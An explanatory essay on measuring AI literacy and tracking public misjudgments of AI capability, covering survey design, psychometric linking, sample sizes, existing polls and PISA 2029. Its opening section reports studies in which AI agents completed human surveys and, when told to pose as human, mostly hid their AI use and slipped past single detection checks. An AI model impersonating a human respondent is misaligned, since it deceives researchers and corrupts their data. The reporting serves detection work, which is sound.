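An AI agent can complete a survey without the respondent reading the questions. Xu and Malkin believe that none of their 2025 participants used one, but in February 2026 they tested three commercial agents on the same survey. The agents completed it in 63 of 270 attempts. Google's Gemini refused every time because it recognized from the consent form that the survey needed human answers. When the survey asked people not to use AI, Anthropic's Claude also refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 attempts. A question about AI use worked surprisingly well, since the agents disclosed it in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed.

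That question works much less well when the user has told the agent to pose as a human. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, gave nine agent set-ups this instruction and ran each through a survey about AI 40 times. Only one regularly disclosed AI use, in 40 per cent of its runs. Every set-up failed at least one of the researchers' other checks in some of its runs, but no single check reliably caught all nine. The researchers therefore recommend combining several kinds of check.

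They also compared the agents' answers with those of 3,242 American adults. The agents differed most from people in their written answers, and much less in their ratings of AI expertise, trust in AI and frequency of use. If a poll used only such ratings, it could be hard to tell that agents had answered it.

The advantage of written answers may be smaller than it appears. Rilla and colleagues turned each text into a long list of numbers and measured how far the agents' average was from the human average. Distances across many numbers tend to be larger than distances on a single rating, so part of the advantage may come from the method. A clear difference between averages also doesn't mean a researcher can identify a particular answer as AI-written.

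Agents are cheap enough for dishonest respondents to make a profit. All but one of the set-ups cost between almost nothing and 60 cents per survey, and the other cost $1.81, while the human participants had received £0.75 each. Rilla and colleagues cite estimates that agents are still rare on most survey sites. However, they tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current agents may be harder to detect.

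The practical difficulty for AI literacy researchers is that most of their tests contain no written answers. They could ask people to explain one or two choices in a sentence, but someone would have to read the explanations. The researchers would also have to decide how to treat a respondent who knew the answer and used a chatbot only to correct the grammar.

### What people stand to gain

A test can work well in research and fail as a certificate, even if the questions are identical.

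| Use of the score | Who benefits from a high score | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous research for a flat fee | Nobody | Careless answers, or AI used to save effort |
| A certificate or a job application | The person taking the test | Cramming, looking answers up and repeated attempts |
| Proof that an employer has trained its staff | The employer and the staff | An easy test, or a self-report scale that everyone passes |

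Most of the evidence for these tests comes from research participants, who had no reason to prepare. If a company gives AICOS to job applicants who have studied the published answers, it can't compare their scores fairly with those of people who haven't. Verí also warns that researchers have not validated any of these tests' cut-offs as pass marks for work.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose the pass mark is 8 out of 12 and an employee has a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right. The employee has a 44 per cent chance of passing on the first attempt and an 82 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if the questions are new each time and the employee learns nothing in between.

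EU law has given employers a reason to take an interest in such tests. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Markus and colleagues cite this duty as a reason for measuring AI literacy. The European Commission later proposed replacing the duty with one for itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy training. The proposal was part of the package that led to the amendment in force since July 2026, so the 2024 wording may no longer describe what employers must do. Neither that wording nor the Commission's proposal named a test or set a pass mark.

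An employer that only needs to show it has trained its staff can do so more honestly with attendance records and course materials than with an easy test. To find out whether the training worked, it should test people anonymously and keep the results out of decisions about pay and promotion.

### What the remedies cost

Time limits leave people less time to look up answers, but they also penalise slow readers and people working in a second language. In the AICOS study, slower participants knew as much as faster ones, so a strict limit would have given the slower ones lower scores for the same knowledge. It would also do little to stop someone from using a chatbot, which can answer a multiple-choice question in seconds.

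Supervision is much more effective against look-ups and AI assistance. Xu and Malkin suggest that recruitment sites offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams. But people who agree to this may differ from those who refuse, and being watched makes some people nervous. A supervised test without aids also measures what people can remember, which matters less in a job where they can look things up.

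Paying people for accuracy encourages them to try harder and, in prediction tasks that use the Brier score, to state the probabilities they believe. But it also rewards them for looking up answers or trying the items on the system, so it works best under supervision or when the answers don't exist yet.

Rotating the questions makes memorised answers less useful. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so test developers have to try them out first and keep some old ones to make scores comparable across versions. This takes a lot of work. Markus and colleagues tried out 107 questions and kept 51.

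Live tasks are the hardest to pass by memorising vocabulary, and using AI isn't cheating if the aim is to measure skill at using it. The main drawback is that each person completes only a few tasks. Suppose a hospital watches nurses handle ten cases with its AI triage system and plants an error in three of them. A nurse who normally catches four errors in five has only a 51 per cent chance of catching all three, so requiring a perfect result would fail about half of such nurses. A nurse who catches only half of all errors would still pass one time in eight.

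## How could misjudgments of AI be tracked over time?

Observing nurses as they handle ten cases, or polling a country once, measures misjudgments at a single point in time. Tracking them over several years takes more than repeating the measure, because people's accuracy can fall while their beliefs improve.

A pollster could ask the public how often a particular chatbot fills in a standard tax form correctly, and a researcher could run the chatbot to measure the actual rate.

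| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief | 45% | 55% | +10 points |
| Actual success rate | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Error (belief minus success rate) | +5 points | −25 points | −30 points |

People noticed that the chatbot had improved and raised their estimates, but only by a quarter as much as its score rose. A newspaper that printed only the bottom row could report that the public had become five times worse at judging AI. Error can also shrink without anyone learning anything. If people had said 80 per cent in both years, their error would have fallen from 40 points to zero simply because the chatbot's score rose to match their estimate.

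The change in error is the change in belief minus the change in capability, so a tracker has to record belief and capability separately. An analyst with both series can also express an error as a delay. If the chatbot's success rate rose steadily over the year, it passed 55 per cent after about four and a half months, so the public's belief was about seven and a half months out of date. This estimate is rough, since some people may have said 55 per cent because it is near the middle of the scale.

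### Building the tracker

The investigators would start with a large bank of short, concrete tasks, sampled from what people bring to AI systems at home and at work. The size of the bank matters as much as the number of respondents. Suppose the gap between people's beliefs and AI's actual success varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 35 points. With 48 tasks, the margin of error for the average gap is 1.96 × 35 / √48, or about ±10 points, however many people answer. With 200 tasks, it is about ±5. Each person can answer just a random dozen. Estimates of change over time are usually more precise than this if the tasks stay the same, because the tasks people misjudge badly one year are often ones they misjudge the next.

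Then the investigators would name the systems. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 44 per cent of American adults used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini and 17 per cent Copilot. A question about the free version of ChatGPT would therefore be about something nearly half of respondents know. The investigators should also ask officials and experts about one of the most capable systems, because rules on AI often concern those. For the public, I would name the product rather than the model behind it, since few people know which model they are using. The investigators would record the model themselves.

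Because products can change while people are still answering, the investigators would run each system on every task many times when the survey opens and again when it closes. They would store the results with the date, version and settings. If a task's success rate shifts by more than chance would explain, they can leave the task out of that wave's accuracy scores but keep people's answers to track beliefs over time.

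For tracking misjudgments over time, asking for a success rate ("Out of 100 attempts, how many would it get right?") works better than asking for true or false. The wording can stay the same for years, so people's answers remain comparable even though the correct answer changes quickly.

The tracker also needs anchor items, questions that investigators keep unchanged so that they can compare scores across waves. These should cover principles that change slowly, for example that a chatbot can give different answers when asked the same question twice, or that a confident tone is not evidence of a correct answer.

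Investigators could most easily go wrong when they replace old tasks. Benchmark designers usually drop tasks that every leading system can do, because those tasks no longer show which system is better. But a task that the system always gets right and half the public thinks it can't do is one of the most informative for tracking beliefs. Dropping such tasks also biases the results. Suppose a system averages 70 per cent on 200 tasks, and the investigators replace 50 that it always gets right with 50 that it gets right 20 per cent of the time. Its average falls to 50 per cent, and people who still expect 70 per cent now appear to overestimate it by 20 points.

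Investigators should set the rules for replacing tasks before the first survey wave. They could retire a task when people no longer bring it to AI systems, when its answer has leaked, or when both the system and nearly all respondents have reached the top of the scale. They should choose its replacement at random from the tasks people currently bring, whether or not the system can do it. Running old and new tasks side by side for one wave shows how much the swap alone moved the averages. Statistical offices have a similar problem with price indexes. When shops stop selling a product, the offices must replace it in the index without mistaking the effect of the switch for inflation.

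Users, officials and experts should all get the same set of tasks, in the same words, even if the experts find some of them crude. Each group can also have its own extra questions. Analysts should separate long-standing users from new ones. Suppose a third of adults use chatbots and on average expect them to succeed 70 per cent of the time. Over two years, more cautious people, who expect 50 per cent, start using them, and the share of adults who use chatbots rises to 49 per cent. Even if nobody changes their mind, the average among users falls to about 64 per cent.

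### When a question becomes easier on its own

Suppose one anchor item asks what "hallucination" means when applied to AI, and then a popular television series uses the word. Far more people will answer correctly without having learned anything else about AI. Psychometricians call this item drift, a change in a question's difficulty that has little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure.

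Researchers can often detect drift in one item by comparing its change in difficulty with that of the other items. They could use the item response model described earlier, with every slope fixed at 1 and the average ability in each wave set to 0. If people know more in the second wave, every anchor item will look easier by roughly the same amount, which is the gain in average ability.

| Anchor item | Difficulty, first wave | Difficulty, second wave | Apparent fall |
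|---|---|---|---|
| The same question can get different answers | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| A confident tone is not evidence | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Language models learn from huge amounts of text | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| A source that a chatbot cites may not exist | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The meaning of "hallucination" | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

In this invented example, the average fall in difficulty is 0.5 with all five items and 0.3 without the one about hallucination. A person of average ability in the first wave had a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0. The average person in the second wave would have a 62 per cent chance by the first estimate and 57 per cent by the second. The investigators drop the hallucination item because it drifted, then add 0.3 to all the second-wave abilities and difficulties. This step, called linking, puts both versions of the test on one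 scale, including any new questions that only the second group answered.

Linking fails if most of the anchor items drift together, because the drift then looks the same as learning in the statistics. This would happen if more respondents used chatbots to answer the questions. An anchor can also become untrue. If chatbots stopped inventing sources, the fourth item in the table would need a new answer key or a replacement. Specialists should therefore reread every anchor before each wave, and the investigators should watch for AI-assisted answers throughout.

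### How many people each wave needs

To detect a change of d in a share that starts near p, the number of people needed in each wave is about

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of size d. Detecting a change of 5 points from about 50 per cent requires an n of 2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,570.

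| People in each wave | Smallest change they can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 129, as in the survey of state legislative offices | 17 points |
| About 514, as in the two surveys of local officials | 9 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |
| 5,119, as in Pew's February 2026 survey | 3 points |

These figures assume that each wave is an independent random sample and that everyone answers the question. If each person gets 12 of 200 tasks, tracking one task takes nearly 17 times as many people. Real polls also weight their answers to match the population, which makes them less precise. Pew Research Center reports a margin of error of ±1.6 points for its 5,119 respondents, while a simple random sample of that size would have about ±1.4. A similarly weighted poll would need about a third more people, or about 2,100 per wave.

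Surveying the same panel of people in each wave can considerably reduce the sample needed to detect a change. If people's answers in the two waves correlate at ρ, the required sample is (1 − ρ) times the size needed with new respondents each time. With a correlation of 0.6, about 630 people are enough to detect a 5-point change, and the smallest change detectable among 129 officials falls from 17 points to 11. But panel members drop out, officials lose elections, and someone asked about how a chatbot handles tax forms may then try it, which could change their later answers. A common compromise is to keep part of the panel for each new wave and recruit new people for the rest, so that analysts can check whether returning members differ from newcomers.

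It may be better to test nearly all the officials in one legislature than a few from each of fifty. If 80 of a chamber's 100 members answer, the chance error in the share who know a given fact is only about ±5 points, compared with ±11 for 80 people from a very large population. The result would not apply to other legislatures, and the 20 who refused may know less. But even in the worst case, 20 missing answers leave far less uncertainty than thousands of unanswered emails.

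### What existing surveys already track

Pew Research Center's awareness series is long and uses good samples, but it records only how much people have heard about AI, without measuring what AI can do. A wording change also makes the 2026 figure hard to compare with earlier ones. Through 2025, a sentence before the question explained that AI learns to do human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew dropped that sentence for all respondents in 2026, so it is unclear how much of the small change from 47 per cent in 2025 to 48 per cent in 2026 is due to the wording. If the old introduction had reminded people of things they had heard, dropping it could have hidden a larger rise.

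In the same questionnaire, Pew randomly split respondents into two groups for some questions about particular chatbots. If it had kept the old introduction for one group, it could have detected a wording effect of about 4 or 5 points. A tracker should keep the old wording for one random group whenever it changes an anchor item.

Pew's question on chatbot use also changed. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they ever use one. The share rose from 33 to 49 per cent, which is too large a rise to dismiss, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

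A stable series can be just as hard to interpret. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in summer 2023, with little movement in between. AI systems improved greatly over those three years. People may have noticed the improvement without feeling any differently about AI, or they may not have noticed it. A question about feelings can't distinguish between the two.

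The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to the design proposed here, because its monthly surveys ask experts, superforecasters and the public many of the same questions. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey for the first time. The question was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The institute could also match the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters across the two surveys, which showed individual changes that can't be seen in the average. Of this group, 15 per cent had raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 per cent had lowered it by more than one.

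Nobody can score those forecasts before 2040, and the panel's questions about benchmarks also concern the future. Asking the panel whether a named chatbot can do each of a dozen everyday tasks would be a cheap way to start tracking beliefs about what AI can do now. However, the panel has no separate group of elected officials. *Introducing LEAP* also describes it as a three-year project, so someone would have to extend it to track beliefs for longer.

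### The OECD's test for 15-year-olds

The largest planned measurement is the 2029 round of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares 15-year-old students in reading, mathematics and science. Each round also has an "innovative domain", and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs PISA, has chosen media and AI literacy for 2029. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) will run the round in more than 90 countries and economies. ACER's chief executive, Lisa Rodgers, says in The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy* that the field trial will take place in 2028 and the main survey in 2029.

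Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) present a first draft of the framework in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* and expect to revise its descriptions of student performance after a pilot study and the field trial. Slides on the draft, *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment*, describe a one-hour test and a six-minute questionnaire. Some tasks will be short, with multiple-choice or brief written answers. In longer tasks, students will use several tools in a simulated computer environment.

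In the draft's main example, a student plays a journalist whose manager sends a trending news story through a chat tool. The student searches a simulated internet, decides whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, and sends back links to supporting sources. The student might then use a simulated AI system to make a picture or polish a caption for a social media post. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want to observe what students do because their answers to abstract multiple-choice questions may not reflect how they would act.

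This tests conduct much better than a self-report scale does, but most of it concerns judging media rather than what AI can do. The task closest to measuring the latter is "To Use AI or Not?", in which students read several scenarios and indicate where they would use a system such as a chatbot. The draft lists it under ethical and responsible action. A student might reject the chatbot because it would do the job badly or because using it would be cheating, so the choice alone wouldn't show what the student thinks the chatbot can do. Asking "Would it do this well?" separately from "Should you use it?" would fix that.

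Simulated AI has a large advantage for an international test, since every student uses the same system and the correct answers can't change partway through. But the results can't show whether students are right about the chatbots on their own phones. Another proposed task, in which students decide whether an image is AI-generated, is especially prone to becoming outdated. The images that the developers choose for the 2028 trial may be much easier to recognise than the ones students see a year or two later.

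PISA is also slow. OECD (2026) published the main results of the 2025 round in September 2026 and plans to release the full results of that round's innovative domain, on learning in the digital world, in May 2027. A similar delay would put the full AI results in 2031, about three years after the field trial. Because the innovative domain normally changes each round, the 2029 round may provide only a single reading, not a trend. That reading could still be valuable for comparing countries, and a faster national tracker could reuse some of PISA's tasks.

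### Who should run a tracker?

AI companies have the systems, usage logs and money to track misjudgments, but they benefit if the public appears well informed about errors or too pessimistic about capabilities. Pollsters know how to sample people but rarely run AI systems, while evaluators such as METR know how to test AI systems but rarely survey people. A university could do both, though its funding might end after three years, just as the series of measurements became useful.

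I think the work is best divided. A national statistical office or an independent pollster would question people, and a separate evaluator would run and score the systems without seeing the survey results. A small board, including psychometricians and people from the occupations whose tasks are in the bank, would apply the replacement rules. Companies could contribute to a common fund but shouldn't choose the tasks or see them in advance. Since running a task on a company's product sends the task to its servers, the evaluator should use ordinary accounts and, where possible, opt out of training on its inputs. Once a task leaves the bank, the organisers could publish it with its full history and anonymous answers, so that critics could check old answer keys without seeing current ones.

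Publishing a single index of public understanding would undo much of this care, because it can hide people's errors or the direction of those errors. Suppose Ruth, the statistics teacher, gives her chatbot a 30 per cent chance of solving proofs that it solves 90 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance of getting page numbers right when it does so 30 per cent of the time. Her average error is zero because she underestimates the chatbot by 60 points on proofs and overestimates it by 60 on page numbers. An index of absolute errors would show an average error of 60 points, but not that she needs to trust the chatbot more with proofs and less with page numbers.

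A price index can weight goods by what people spend on them, but beliefs about AI have no natural weight. Weighting tasks by how often people do them would let film recommendations count for more than drug doses. Weighting them by potential harm would require the organisers to decide how many bad essays equal one missed appeal deadline, and changing those weights could turn a rise in the index into a fall. Supporters of an index can still argue that governments pay attention to single figures such as the inflation rate, and that journalists will invent one if the organisers don't. If the organisers need a headline, they could print the expected and actual success rates for one kind of task, such as "People expect this chatbot to get 55 in 100 tax forms right; it gets 80 right", and list the tasks with the largest gaps underneath.
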